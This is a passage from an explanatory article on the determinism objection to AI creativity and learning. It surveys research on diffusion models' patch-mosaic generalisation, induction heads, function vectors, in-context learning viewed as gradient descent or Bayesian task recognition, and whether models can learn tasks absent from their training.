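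Kamb and Ganguli worked out the best that any network could do under these restrictions. For each pixel, their formula compares the surrounding patch with every patch of the same size in the training images, wherever it occurs, and gives each training patch a weight:

weight ∝ exp(−d²/2v)

Here d is the distance between the two patches, after scaling the training patch to match the current stage, and v is the amount of noise. The pixel then moves towards a weighted average of the central pixels of the training patches. The weights are again a softmax, with the noise as the temperature, so the closest patch gets nearly all the weight as the noise falls. Pixels far apart can end up matching patches from different training images, which makes the result a mosaic.

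Both restrictions contribute. With translation symmetry alone, the formula produces only shifted copies of the training images. With locality alone, it can combine patches from different training images, but each patch must keep its original position.

Their simplest example has a training set of two pictures, one all black and one all white. A perfect learner could produce only those two. A model that works on patches of 3 × 3 pixels can produce any black-and-white picture in which each pixel has the majority colour of the patch around it. Vertical stripes at least two pixels wide qualify. On a 32 × 32 image whose edges wrap around, these striped patterns and the two plain pictures total 4,870,846, before counting any other design.

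To test the theory, Kamb and Ganguli gave the formula and trained networks the same starting noise and compared the pictures they produced. The table shows the median r² over 100 pictures, where 1 is a perfect match. The last column shows the result for a formula that always produces a memorised training image.

| Training images | Network | Patch formula | Memorising formula |
|---|---|---|---|
| Handwritten digits (MNIST) | ResNet | 0.94 | 0.61 |
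| Clothing (FashionMNIST) | ResNet | 0.94 | 0.68 |
| Animals and vehicles (CIFAR10) | ResNet | 0.95 | 0.42 |
| Faces (CelebA) | ResNet | 0.96 | 0.47 |
| Animals and vehicles (CIFAR10) | UNet with attention | 0.77 | 0.48 |

The formula for the ResNets, which are purely convolutional, involves no training, but it uses a patch size that shrinks as the picture forms. Kamb and Ganguli could not predict this size in advance, so they measured it from the trained networks. Apart from that measurement, the formula needs only the training images and the starting noise to predict quite closely a picture that, as a whole, resembles none of the training images.

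These pictures are a direct counterexample to the idea that an output can't be new if training determines it, because they are both new and almost entirely predictable. In the content sense of "determined", training determines the parts of each picture but not the whole. Under the formula, each final pixel exactly matches the centre of some training patch, but no training image contained that arrangement. This is a modest kind of what Boden calls combinational creativity.

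It also produces mistakes. The networks trained on clothing made trousers with three legs and tops with three sleeves, and the formula reproduced these errors. In the late stages the patches are less than about five pixels wide, so part of the picture develops into a leg with no information about how many legs are elsewhere.

### From images to language

Quanta Magazine's *Researchers Uncover Hidden Ingredients Behind AI Creativity* (2025) notes that large language models also appear creative but don't rely on locality and translation symmetry. Giulio Biroli, a physicist who studies diffusion models, told the magazine that the theory was very important but "not the whole story".

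The network in the last row of the table includes attention, a mechanism that lets distant parts of the input affect each other directly and that most large language models use throughout. The patch formula still matched this network better than the memorising formula did, but the match fell to 0.77, which suggests how much the patch formula may be missing. The network often seemed to cut a coherent object out of the mosaic that the formula predicted. Kamb and Ganguli left a full account of attention to future work.

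*A Boltzmann Kernel for Discrete Diffusion* (Bechara, Neogi and colleagues, 2026) extended the theory to models that work with a fixed vocabulary of tokens, which brings it closer to text. The tokens here were pixel values in small images. The formula measures the distance between two patches by counting the positions where they differ. With eight possible values per pixel, the formula's top choice matched the trained network's 92% of the time for 3 × 3 patches, 89% for 5 × 5 and 82% for 7 × 7.

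The match weakens because large patches rarely recur. A 3 × 3 patch with eight possible values per cell has about 134 million possible versions, and a 7 × 7 patch has about 2 × 10^44, so the training set contains few close matches. The problem is far worse for language. With K2-Horizon's vocabulary of 250,624 tokens, a window of only five tokens has about 10^27 possible versions, and a language model may read many thousands of tokens at once. Bechara and colleagues also leave attention-based models for future work.

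The theory's starting point is the part most likely to carry over to language models. A language model that fitted its training text perfectly and did nothing else would have no prediction for a passage it had never seen. A real model's output there depends on how the network generalises, which its design and training both influence. Kamb and Ganguli's formula describes how convolutional image models generalise. It doesn't cover language models, and nothing in it suggests that they also work by matching patches.

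Patch matching would be a poor way to reason. An argument built like the three-legged trousers could have plausible steps that don't fit together, a common fault in text from language models. Attention removes one cause of this fault because each new token can depend on everything before it, including a definition or condition thousands of tokens earlier. A model that uses this access well can carry out reasoning about the prompt that doesn't appear in any patch of its training text.

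## How can a network with fixed weights learn from its prompt?

Long before large language models existed, Cotter and Conwell (1990) proved in *Fixed-weight networks can learn* that a network with fixed weights can approximate one that learns by changing its weights. The theorem covered most of the networks and learning algorithms of the time.

In an ordinary network, a learning rule computes each new weight from the old weight, the input, the output and the error. That rule is a function, so a second network with fixed weights can compute it. Younger, Hochreiter and Conwell (2001), in *Meta-Learning with Backpropagation*, describe how to combine the two networks. Each weight in the original network becomes a signal travelling round a loop, which the second network updates on each pass. The combined network multiplies its input by this signal instead of by a weight. It stores what it learns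 in these signals, using the learning rule contained in its fixed weights.

In *Computing by Means of Physics-Based Optical Neural Networks*, Younger and Redd (2010) tested small networks of this kind on optical hardware, where each weight is a shade of grey that dims a beam of light. They noted that even 35 mm film could hold the weights. A network can't change weights stored on film, so anything it learns must be in the signals. One of their networks, with 29 neurons and 100 connections, worked out an unknown number between −4 and 4 from pairs of inputs and outputs in 13 steps on average.

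Younger and Redd built a standard learning algorithm into the weights piece by piece, whereas Hochreiter, Younger and Conwell (2001), in *Learning To Learn Using Gradient Descent*, used training to find one. They trained a network with 5,373 weights on long sequences of examples. Each sequence came from a different quadratic function of two variables with six random coefficients. At every step, the network received a new pair of inputs and the correct answer for the previous pair, and had to predict the new answer. Since memorising one function was little use for the next sequence, training could reduce the error only by making the network better at working out each function from its first few examples. The trained network could approximate a new function from this family after about 35 examples.

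Younger and colleagues also examined what the trained networks stored. One network had learned the sixteen possible functions with two true-or-false inputs and one true-or-false output. It used four memory cells as a binary code, with a different code for each function. This is task recognition, using the examples to pick out a task already learned in training. Another network, for functions defined by three continuous numbers, stored three continuous values. No list could contain all of those functions, so this is closer to task learning, working out an input-output rule that training had not supplied. The network for quadratic functions also produced a signal that shrank over a sequence. Younger and colleagues believe this signal gave early errors more influence, which would speed up learning.

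Training can therefore fix a procedure for learning as well as a set of answers. The quadratic network was completely determined in the causal sense, but the coefficients of a new function came from the examples, not its training data. The family of functions was narrow, though, and training had covered it thoroughly. Training had also directly rewarded fast learning from examples, whereas pretraining rewards a language model only for predicting text. Researchers have had to look at language models' activations to find out whether they do anything similar.

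### Copying what came next

The simplest mechanism researchers have found for learning from a prompt is the induction head. Attention lets distant tokens affect each other through many units called heads. Each head compares the current token with earlier ones and takes information from those that match. As The Gradient's *In-Context Learning, In Context* explains, researchers at the AI company Anthropic found that heads in two successive layers can combine to follow a simple rule. If A was followed by B earlier, the heads predict B when A appears again.

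Suppose a prompt contains the invented name "Velda Krothen" and later the word "Velda" again, and that each word is one token. The rule works in three steps:

1. A head in an earlier layer adds information about the preceding token to each position. The activations at "Krothen" now include the fact that "Velda" came just before.
2. When "Velda" appears again, the induction head compares it with this information at every earlier position and finds the match at "Krothen".
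3. The head copies "Krothen" forward, which raises its score as the next token.

The weights need no information about anyone called Velda Krothen, because they contain a matching procedure and the prompt supplies the name. Induction heads appear during training at about the time models get better at using their prompts. This suggests that the heads contribute to the improvement, but the timing alone can't prove it.

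Reasoning requires more than copying. An induction head alone could not answer the question about "morving" 7, because the answer, 15, does not appear in that prompt.

### Moving a task to another prompt

A prompt might pair "hot" with "cold" and "tall" with "short", then end with "early". The right answer, "late", isn't in the prompt, so the model has to use what the pairs have in common. In 2023, Eric Todd and colleagues used the term "function vector" for a list of numbers, inside a model, that summarises a task demonstrated by examples like these.

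To get a function vector, researchers run the model on many prompts that demonstrate the same task with different examples. They record the outputs of a small group of attention heads at the end of each prompt, average each head's output across the prompts, and add the averages together. They then give the model a new word with no examples and add the function vector to the model's activations partway through the network. If the demonstrations were pairs of opposites, the model tends to produce the opposite of the new word.

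The experiment separates the task from the examples that conveyed it. The new prompt doesn't indicate that the answer should be an opposite, so that information must come from the function vector the researchers added. But any large model's training data contains thousands of opposites. The function vector may only select an ability already in the weights, which would make the result an example of task recognition.

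### Gradient descent inside attention

A more ambitious proposal is that a model's activations carry out something like training. In *What learning algorithm is in-context learning?*, Akyürek, Schuurmans and colleagues investigated whether transformers, the type of network behind most language models, encode smaller models in their activations and update these smaller models as examples appear in the prompt. A few lines of algebra show how this could work in a simple case.

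Suppose the prompt contains pairs (x_i, y_i) and a new input, x_query. The small model predicts y by multiplying x by a weight w, and w starts at zero. This w is not one of the language model's own weights. The error over all the examples is

L(w) = ½ Σ (w · x_i − y_i)²

Gradient descent changes w in the direction that reduces the error fastest. The gradient is Σ (w · x_i − y_i) x_i, which equals −Σ y_i x_i when w is zero. One step of size η (the learning rate) therefore gives

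w = η Σ y_i x_i

and the prediction for the new input is

η Σ y_i (x_i · x_query)

An attention head computes a sum of the same form. Each earlier token supplies a key and a value, and the current token supplies a query. The head multiplies each value by the dot product of its key and the query, then adds up the results. Standard attention first applies a softmax to the dot products, but a simplified version called linear attention does not. If the keys are the x_i, the values are the η y_i and the query is x_query, linear attention gives exactly the prediction above.

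Take the examples (1, 2) and (2, 4), a query of 3 and a learning rate of 0.2:

| Example | Match with the query | y | Product |
|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 2) | 1 × 3 = 3 | 2 | 6 |
| (2, 4) | 2 × 3 = 6 | 4 | 24 |

The products add up to 30, and 0.2 × 30 = 6, which is correct if the rule is doubling. With the examples (1, 3) and (2, 6) instead, the same computation gives 9, which is correct for tripling, even though the head stores neither rule.

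The learning rate in this example was chosen to give the right answer. With the examples (1, 2) and (3, 6), a rate of 0.2 gives 12 instead of 6, because the step is too large. A deeper network can do better by taking several steps or using another method. According to The Gradient, Akyürek and colleagues found that one-layer transformers behaved much like a single step of gradient descent, while wider and deeper ones matched the solutions of standard regression methods.

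### Do real language models do this?

The algebra shows that attention can perform a step of gradient descent if the weights have suitable values. Shen, Mishra and Khashabi (2024), in *Position*, objected that the evidence came from conditions unlike those in real language models. Earlier experiments had trained networks specifically to learn from examples in the prompt, and the theoretical work had used hand-picked weights with properties that real models' weights lack.

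They also compared learning from the prompt with gradient descent in LLaMA-7B, a language model trained on ordinary text. The two processes changed the model's output probabilities differently, and their performance diverged depending on the dataset and the number of examples. They also differed in how much the order of the examples mattered. Order can't matter in the formula above, because a sum is the same in any order. Shen and colleagues concluded that the equivalence was still an open hypothesis.

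Dherin, Munn and colleagues (2025), in *Learning without training*, took an approach that doesn't depend on hand-picked weights. In a transformer layer, the output of attention goes into a second part, which multiplies it by a matrix of weights. If the matrix were a single weight of 4, and attention supplied 2 without the prompt and 3 with it, the prompt would raise the product from 8 to 12. This is the same effect as temporarily changing the weight from 4 to 6, because 6 times 2 is also 12.

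The same holds for whole matrices. Let W be the weights, a the output of attention without the prompt, and δ the change that the prompt makes to it. The equivalent change in the weights is

ΔW = (Wδ)aᵀ / ‖a‖²

because (W + ΔW)a then equals W(a + δ). Dherin and colleagues stress that the hardware never computes this change. It is a mathematically equivalent description of what the model does.

Goldwaser, Munn and colleagues (2025), in *Equivalence of Context and Parameter Updates in Modern Transformer Blocks*, extended the result to the designs of current language models. They asked the one-billion-weight version of Gemma 3, an open Google model, for a Mars weather forecast in the voice of a slightly annoyed robot. Then they removed the prompt and changed the model's weights to compensate. At 32-bit precision, the altered model chose the same token as the original at every step. But the researchers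 first had to run the original model with the prompt to calculate the changes, and they had to recalculate them for every token.

The equivalence doesn't distinguish learning from any other effect of an input, because it holds for any prompt and even for a network with random weights, which can't do any task. Dherin and colleagues also show that one can describe the changes as steps of gradient descent, but they acknowledge that the same is true of any series of additions to the weights, given a suitable definition of error. Goldwaser and colleagues say that the equivalence doesn't imply that a transformer runs gradient descent.

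Dherin and colleagues have more specific evidence from a transformer trained on regression problems. As it received more examples, the implied weight changes reduced its error much as actual training on those examples did, and the two sets of changes pointed in similar directions. But this network was also trained to learn from examples, so the result doesn't answer Shen and colleagues' objection.

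A prompt can affect the next token exactly as a change of weights would. This equivalence weakens one version of the determinism objection, which holds that a prompt can't teach a model anything because only a change of weights could alter how it computes. Whether the effect counts as learning depends on what the model can do with the prompt.

### When the same model copies and when it works out the answer

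A language model can contain mechanisms that favour different answers to the same prompt. Wen, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Generalization Dynamics of LM Pre-training*, tested which answer wins at successive points in pretraining. They used OLMo 3, an open family whose developers released both the training data and many saved copies of the models from along the way. The main tests covered the versions with 7 billion and 32 billion weights. In each test, a superficial pattern suggested one answer and the actual task required another:

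| What the prompt contains | Question | Superficial answer | Answer to the task |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reviews with "positive" and "negative" swapped | "a smile on your face" | Positive | Negative |
| Algebra problems whose answer is always 83 | −25 = −41 + a | 83 | 16 |
| Sums whose answers run 1, 2, 3 | 68 − 60 | 4 | 8 |
| Obviously true or false statements | A day on Mercury is longer than its year | False | True |
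| No examples | A bat and a ball cost $1.10, and the bat costs $1 more. What does the ball cost? | $0.10 | $0.05 |

For these tests, the researchers compared the probabilities a model gave to the two answers, so a badly formatted reply could not affect the score. In a sixth test, the prompt contained about a hundred unremarkable facts about a historical figure, and the model had to work out who the figure was and answer further questions.

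These tests showed sudden reversals during pretraining, although people commonly assume that models improve steadily. On the sums with answers in counting order, the 32-billion-weight model scored 81% after 2.17 trillion tokens of training, 0% after 2.19 trillion and 81.7% after 2.21 trillion. In the test with a historical figure, it could name Hitler about 90% of the time from 2 trillion tokens onwards, but its accuracy on the further questions swung between 20% and 95% from one saved copy to the next. The smaller model more often gave the superficial answer, and its score on one letter-counting test remained near 0% throughout. Two models from another open family, Apertus, with 8 billion and 70 billion weights, showed similar reversals.

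Several checks make a measurement error unlikely. Scores on ten ordinary datasets stayed stable over the same period. One more training step barely changed the results, even with a large step size, and averaging the weights of five saved copies reduced the swings but did not remove them. The switching also varied by dataset. A copy that followed the superficial pattern on one dataset often did the actual task on another, although the larger models were more consistent.

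Wen and colleagues think general mechanisms compete with shallow ones for a model's limited capacity, and that recent training data determines which prevail. In a small follow-up, they continued training the larger model on data chosen for its earlier effect on the counting test. The model kept doing the sums with one selection, kept continuing the count with another, and still switched between the two with randomly chosen data. They suggest that induction heads might produce some of the superficial answers and function vectors the correct ones, but they measured only the models' behaviour, not either mechanism.

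Wen and colleagues label the superficial answers "parrot" and the others "intelligence", but the first label is a little misleading. When the answers in a prompt run 1, 2, 3, a model that continues with 4 has also picked up a rule that fits those answers, though it is the wrong rule. The tests measured immediate answers from models partway through pretraining, so they don't show how often a finished reasoning model makes the same mistake after writing out its steps.

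Even so, the copies that scored 0% and 81.7% both had frozen weights, and their training differed by only about 1%. We therefore can't tell from frozen weights alone whether a model will do the sums or continue the count.

### Is it learning?

The AI researcher François Chollet argued in 2024 that language models were "basically frozen at inference time" and "not actually learning anything". He had designed ARC-AGI, a set of puzzles made of coloured grids, to resist memorisation. Each puzzle shows a few pairs of grids, and the solver has to find the rule that turns the first grid in each pair into the second, then apply it to a new grid.

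Greenblatt (2024), in *Getting 50% (SoTA) on ARC-AGI with GPT-4o*, replied with an experiment. For each puzzle, OpenAI's GPT-4o wrote about 8,000 short programs that might express the rule. Ordinary software ran them and kept those that reproduced all the example pairs. This method solved 50% of a sample of 100 public test puzzles. Greenblatt argued that, given this result, the following claims can't all be true:

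- Getting a modest score on ARC-AGI requires at least a little learning on each puzzle.
- Choosing among a few thousand programs doesn't count as learning.
- Language models never learn while they are running.

If solving the puzzles requires learning, and selecting among the programs wasn't learning, then the model must have learned something while writing them. Greenblatt therefore rejected the claim that language models never learn while running. Selection alone can't explain the result, because picking the best of 6,000 random Python programs would almost never solve a puzzle.

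A critic can instead deny that the puzzles require learning. A table of stored answers would get a perfect score without learning anything, and Greenblatt granted that the argument fails if GPT-4o had seen many of the answers in training, though he thought this very unlikely. Or GPT-4o may have mostly written common kinds of grid program, and one in several thousand happened to fit. Withholding the example pairs while the model writes its programs would test this, much as withholding the definitions did for invented words. Greenblatt also deserves some of the credit, because he spent days writing worked examples and finding better ways to represent the grids as text.

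In December 2024, OpenAI's o3 scored 75.7% on a partly private set of the puzzles, and 87.5% with far more computing power. Its training data had included the public training puzzles. In a statement quoted by Willison (2024), Chollet credited o3 with "novel task adaptation ability never seen before in the GPT-family models". o3's weights don't change between puzzles either, so fixed weights evidently don't rule out adapting to a new task.

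Part of the remaining dispute is about what "learning" means. If it means only lasting change, a prompt teaches a model nothing. In *Nested Learning*, Behrouz, Razaviyayn and colleagues (2025) compare language models to people with anterograde amnesia, who keep their old memories but can't form new long-term ones. The limitation is real, but people with this condition can still follow a conversation.

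Whether a system is "frozen" also depends on which part of it one looks at. Training counts as learning even though the chips don't change, because the numbers stored in them do. A prompt likewise changes the network's activations while the weights stay fixed. Younger and Redd compared their fixed-weight networks to human working memory, which is thought to hold information in persistent patterns of activity.

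Sewon Min, a researcher who has studied in-context learning, told The Gradient that if learning means gaining a new ability, it requires updating the weights. Min thinks examples in a prompt mainly help a model locate abilities it acquired in training. Other researchers have formalised this idea as Bayesian inference about which familiar task the prompt contains. This is an empirical claim, and it would be false if a model could use the examples in its prompt to master a kind of task that its training had not covered.

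## Can a model learn from its prompt a task that was absent from training?

If a model could do only task recognition and not task learning, its training would determine what it does in the range sense, because no prompt could get it to perform a task that was absent from its training.

### The Bayesian account

Xie, Liang and colleagues (2021) gave task recognition a mathematical form in *An Explanation of In-context Learning as Implicit Bayesian Inference*. One of their prompts reads "Albert Einstein was German", then "Mahatma Gandhi was Indian", then "Marie Curie was". Short biographies in the training data often go from a name to a nationality to an occupation. To predict such text well, a model has to infer from the first few sentences what kind of document it is reading. The same skill lets it infer that this prompt calls for a nationality and answer "Polish".

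In general terms:

p(output | prompt) = Σ p(output | task, prompt) × p(task | prompt)

The sum runs over the tasks known from training. For each one, the model's answer if it were certain of the task counts in proportion to how probable the task is, given the prompt. Bayes' rule supplies that probability:

p(task | prompt) ∝ p(prompt | task) × p(task)

Here p(task) is the probability that training gives the task before the model reads the prompt. Each example raises the probability of tasks that fit it well and lowers the probability of those that fit it badly. After enough examples, one task usually has nearly all the probability. But a task outside the support starts with a probability of zero, and because each example only multiplies that probability, no number of examples can raise it.

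Xie and colleagues proved that a predictor that fits its training distribution exactly will settle on the right task as examples accumulate, provided that the tasks are different enough to tell apart. The prompt's format can differ from anything in training. For example, a prompt might jump from Einstein to Gandhi to Curie, which no biography does. But the proof assumes that the task belongs to the training family, so it doesn't cover tasks outside that family.

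They also trained small networks on about 10 million tokens of artificial text, generated by five tasks. Given 64 examples, a 4-layer transformer answered 60% of the test prompts correctly, and a 16-layer one answered 85%. When the prompts came from five other tasks, in-context learning failed. Wies, Levine and Shashua (2023) proved a similar result in *The Learnability of In-Context Learning*. If the training text is a mixture of tasks, a model with fixed weights can learn those tasks efficiently from its prompt, but more by identifying the task than by learning it.

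Five tasks are very few, though, and Xie and colleagues' proof is about a perfect predictor. Real networks fit their training data imperfectly, and this matters a great deal.

### A slope missing from the training data

Suppose that half of the training sequences follow the rule y = x and half follow y = −x, with random noise of variance 1 added to y. A new prompt contains the examples (1, 0.5) and (2, 1), which come from a line with slope 0.5.

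A Bayesian who believes the slope is either +1 or −1 compares how well each fits. With slope +1, the errors are 0.5 and 1, and their squares add up to 1.25. With slope −1, the errors are 1.5 and 3, and their squares add up to 11.25. If the noise follows a bell curve, each slope gets a weight of exp(−½ × sum of squared errors), which is 0.535 for +1 and 0.0036 for −1. The probabilities are therefore 99.33% and 0.67%, and the estimated slope is 0.9933 − 0.0067, or about 0.987.

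Ridge regression, a standard statistical method, can return any slope but pulls its estimate a little towards zero. If slopes vary around zero with a variance of 1, its formula is

slope = Σxy / (Σx² + 1) = 2.5 / 6 = 0.417

The two methods diverge further when the prompt repeats the same two examples ten times:

| Method | Two examples | Same examples ten times over |
|---|---|---|
| Two known slopes | 0.987 | 1.00 |
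| Ridge regression | 0.417 | 0.49 |
| True slope | 0.5 | 0.5 |

With more evidence, ridge regression approaches the correct answer, while the two-slope method converges on a wrong one. For a new x of 10, the two-slope method now predicts 10 instead of 5.

When the slope is always +1 or −1, no method has a lower average error than the two-slope method, so a network that did as well as possible in training would use it. Ridge regression is also Bayesian, but it starts with a bell curve of probability over all slopes instead of putting all the probability on two. Researchers can find out which method a trained network resembles by testing it on slopes that were absent from its training.

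### When training rewards memorising

Raventós, Paul and colleagues (2023) ran this test with small transformers in *Pretraining task diversity and the emergence of non-Bayesian in-context learning for regression*. Each task was a linear rule with eight slopes instead of one, and each prompt contained up to 16 noisy examples. The researchers trained every network on 128 million sequences but varied how many tasks those sequences came from. They then compared the networks' predictions with those of ridge regression and the Bayesian method that considers only the training tasks.

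With up to about 64 training tasks, the networks behaved like the memorising Bayesian method and did poorly on new tasks. With more tasks, they moved towards ridge regression. The clearest change came somewhere between 16,384 and 32,768 tasks. More training on the same tasks made a network's predictions more like the memorising method's below that threshold and more like ridge regression's above it. Networks above the threshold solved new tasks about as well as any method can.

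Training scored the networks only on the tasks in their list, and the memorising method had the lowest possible training error for every list length. The networks above the threshold had slightly higher training error than this minimum, but they could solve tasks that were not on the list. Under the Bayesian account with a fixed list, those tasks have a probability of zero.

Raventós and colleagues tested whether a network with 30,000 tasks to store might remember each one vaguely, so that the blurred memories overlap and cover the gaps between tasks. They blurred the memorising method by the amount that worked best on new tasks, and the networks still did better. Training a smaller network four times as long also left the threshold unchanged, which counts against the idea that the networks above it just needed more time to memorise.

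The threshold also rose fairly slowly as the tasks became more complex, from about 16,000 tasks with 8 slopes to about 66,000 with 32. The number of tasks needed to cover the space of possible tasks closely grows exponentially with the number of slopes, so the networks can't have been relying on a near-copy of every possible task.

A critic can still call this filling in gaps between training tasks. The new tasks were absent from training, but they were drawn from the same normal distribution as the training tasks and so lay among them. A harder test would exclude a whole region of tasks from training.

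### Leaving out a region

In *When can in-context learning generalize out of task distribution?*, Goddard, Smith and colleagues (2025) did this with linear rules that have ten slopes, scaled so that each rule corresponds to a point on a ten-dimensional sphere. They chose one point as the pole, trained each network only on rules within a certain angle of it, then tested the network on rules from all over the sphere.

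When the training rules extended less than about 120° from the pole, networks did well in that region and worse outside it. When the rules extended further, networks did about equally well everywhere, including on rules almost opposite the pole. With noisy examples, the change came at about 135°. The Bayesian method that is optimal for the training region can't generalize this way, because it can at best choose the rule in that region closest to the true one. If the region extends 120° from the pole, the closest rule to one directly opposite the pole is still 60° away.

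This result also bears on the claim that models can only interpolate within the convex hull of their training data. That claim means little without a specified space, which this experiment provides. Each rule has a position along the axis through the pole, from +1 at the pole to −1 at the opposite point. Every rule within 120° of the pole has a position of at least −0.5, so any weighted average of those rules does too. A rule 175° from the pole has a position of −0.996, which is well outside the hull of the training rules, yet the network could learn it from examples.

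The region missing from training was smaller than the angles suggest, however. In ten dimensions, most of a sphere's surface lies near its equator, so about 94% of it is within 120° of any given pole, and over 99% is within 135°. The networks needed training rules from nearly the whole sphere before they could handle the rest, although the rest contained the rules least like those in training. Networks trained within 45° of the pole, which is less than 1% of the surface, showed weaker signs of the same ability. They did better on the far side than the optimal method for their region could.

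The number of tasks and their spread both matter. Goddard and colleagues trained 480 more networks on lists of 4 to 2,048 rules, taken from regions of the sphere of different sizes. Some networks learned only the rules on their list, some could learn new rules from the same region, and some could learn rules from anywhere on the sphere.

### Generalising first and memorising later

If memorising gives the lowest training error, it is puzzling that training ever produces anything else. *You Don't Need Feature Learning to Do In-Context Learning* (Turnbull and Simon, 2026) offers an explanation based on kernel regression, a simpler method than a neural network. It predicts by comparing a new prompt with all the training prompts, using a fixed measure of similarity, so mathematicians can work out in advance what it will learn and in what order.

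They gave it the task designed by Raventós and colleagues, in one case with only 16 training tasks. As the number of training prompts grew, the method went through three phases:

1. It learned the average of the training tasks and applied that to every prompt.
2. It came close to ridge regression and did well on new tasks.
3. It memorised the 16 tasks, and its error on new tasks rose again.

The order follows from the memorising formula, which one can approximate by adding up simple terms and then increasingly complicated ones. Each simple term multiplies only a few numbers from the prompt, such as an example's x, its y and the new x. Attention adds up the same products in the construction that performs a step of gradient descent. The simple terms depend on the average and spread of the training tasks, and by themselves they nearly amount to ridge regression. The complicated terms depend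 on exactly which tasks were on the list. A method that learns simple terms first will therefore come close to ridge regression before it memorises the tasks.

Turnbull and Simon conclude that the general solution is "really just underfitting the memorizing solution". They also tested transformers, keeping the number of training tasks the same but removing the finer statistical details that distinguished the list of tasks from a bell curve. The networks then took much longer to memorise. This suggests that the threshold depends less on the number of tasks than on how closely the tasks as a group resemble a bell curve.

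The ability is in a sense a defect, as the phrase "just underfitting" suggests. Turnbull and Simon compare it to the image models, which could produce new pictures only because they fell short of the training optimum. For the determinism objection, this means that nobody can deduce a network's limits from what would have been optimal on its training data. It also means that the ability may be temporary. The theory predicts that kernel regression always memorises in the end, given enough data. Raventós and colleagues saw no sign of this in transformers above the threshold, but they could train them for only a limited time.

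### Changing the labels

Nobody can list all the tasks in a large language model's training data, so researchers tried to make familiar tasks at least partly new. The classic experiments, on models from 2020 to 2023, changed the labels in prompts such as a list of film reviews marked "positive" or "negative".

Pan, Gao and colleagues (2023), in *What In-Context Learning "Learns" In-Context*, tested models on 16 sets of classification problems. In one version, they randomly assigned the labels on the prompt's examples. The examples could still show, for instance, that the task was to judge reviews, but not which ones were positive, so any success had to come from recognizing a task learned in training. Even the smallest GPT-3 model, with about 350 million weights, scored around 10 points above chance with eight such examples. Larger models and longer prompts hardly improved on this.

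In another version, they replaced the labels with meaningless numbers and shuffled the meanings for every prompt, so the model had to learn from the examples which number went with which kind of review. Small models did badly, but accuracy rose steeply with model size. With 16 examples, the largest GPT-3 model did as well as it did with the real labels.

Wei and colleagues (2023), in *Larger language models do in-context learning differently*, swapped the labels in the prompt's examples, so that good reviews counted as negative. They kept the normal labels for scoring, so a model that followed the prompt would score below 50%. One of OpenAI's larger models, text-davinci-002, fell from 90.3% to 22.5%, so it mostly followed the prompt. Smaller models kept giving the normal answers or fell only to chance. Google's PaLM fell as low as 31%, but versions of it fine-tuned to follow instructions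 stayed at chance or above, because that training had made them rely more on the usual meanings of the words.

Kossen, Gal and Rainforth (2023), in *In-Context Learning Learns Label Relationships but Is Not Conventional Learning*, concluded that models can learn truly novel tasks from a prompt but have trouble overcoming preferences from pretraining. Even models that learned swapped labels were usually significantly less accurate with them than with the original ones. Wang, Tang and colleagues (2024), in *Investigating the Pre-Training Dynamics of In-Context Learning*, reported that recognition and learning compete during pretraining, and that the more they compete, the worse the model is at in-context learning. That fits the sudden reversals that Wen and colleagues later found between saved copies of the same model.

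Recognition alone can't explain the results with shuffled numbers, because the prompt was the only source of the labels' meanings. But the models already knew how to tell a good review from a bad one, so they only had to learn which label to use for each. Pan and colleagues acknowledged that a model might connect the new labels to concepts it already had, which one could consider an advanced form of recognition.

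### New labels on a new rule

*Can In-Context Learning Really Generalize to Out-of-Distribution Tasks?* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2025) tests new labels and new rules separately. The researchers trained a small transformer from scratch on prompts in which a linear rule sorted the inputs into classes, and each prompt used its own labels. If training had included enough different labels, the network could use new ones. After the researchers changed the rule from linear to quadratic, the network failed even when the prompt contained the right label, and training on a wider range of labels didn't help.

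They found the same limit in experiments without labels. They trained networks on linear rules, on quadratic rules or on rules computed by small neural networks, and tested each on all three families. Within its own family, a network's error fell nearly to zero. On another family, it did about as well as the rule from its own family that best fit the examples. A network trained on straight lines therefore fits a straight line even to points from a curve. For example, the points (−2, 4), (−1, 1), (1, 1) and (2, 4) lie on the curve y = x². The best line through zero is flat, so it predicts 0 for an x of 3, where the curve gives 9. More examples from the curve would improve the line, but the network would still fit a straight one.

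Networks trained on several families tended to use whichever family had the lowest error on the examples. Wang and colleagues conclude that in-context learning selects a kind of function known from training and adjusts it to the prompt, but does not learn truly novel functions. This is broader than the recognition in the two-slope example, because the adjusted function may be new. Their conclusion is compatible with the results on linear rules, where all the new tasks were still linear.

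The researchers also tested Llama-3-8B, an open language model released in 2024. Each prompt applied a random linear rule to the lists of numbers that represent words inside the model, and the model had to choose among ten answers. Its accuracy stayed close to the 10% expected from guessing, even with hundreds of examples. When they repeated example pairs, so that the model could find the answer earlier in the prompt, its accuracy was far higher.

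Linear rules are easy for a small transformer trained on them, so this failure shows that a rule's simplicity doesn't guarantee that a language model can learn it. But the failure is weak evidence about more ordinary new tasks, because the rule used numbers that no text mentions, the model was small, and it had to answer without writing down any steps.

### A larger test on language models

de Wynter (2025), in *Is In-Context Learning Learning?*, tested four models on nine tasks, collecting 1.89 million predictions from each model. The models were GPT-4 Turbo, GPT-4o, Mixtral 8x7B and Phi-3.5 MoE. In the simplest task, the model had to decide whether a string of binary digits contained an even number of zeros. Others involved checking a path through a maze or adding up transactions at a vending machine. Most of the inputs were strings of arbitrary symbols, so that the models had to rely on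 the prompt.

Prompts contained up to 100 examples. To catch memorised answers, de Wynter gave 5% of the items wrong labels, so a model that had learned the task perfectly would score 95%. The table shows the highest accuracy for any kind of prompt, averaged over the models, alongside the best of several older machine-learning methods trained on 2,000 examples:

| Task | Language models | Older method |
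|---|---|---|
| Find a fixed pattern in a string | 94% | 87% |
| Even number of zeros | 80% | 95% |
| Check the result of a series of stack operations | 73% | 72% |
| Check that one string is another reversed | 61% | 72% |
| Check a route through a maze | 63% | not tested |
| Compute a vending machine balance | 16% | not tested |

Accuracy generally rose with the number of examples and peaked at 50 to 100. With enough examples, the models did about as well when the instructions were random words as when they were sensible, which suggests that the models got most of their information from the examples. They learned some tasks better than others. Scores for checking a maze route and finding a pattern were 31 points apart, even though both tasks need only a simple machine with no separate memory.

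For each task, de Wynter also prepared five sets of test items, the first from the same distribution as the examples and the others progressively further from it. Accuracy declined as the distance grew, but by only about two percentage points on average from the first set to the last. The decline was steeper when the prompt told the model to work in steps, and steepest for GPT-4o, which lost about 11 points. De Wynter concludes that in-context learning fits the mathematical definition of learning but is not robust, because models pick up accidental regularities in the examples along with the rule.

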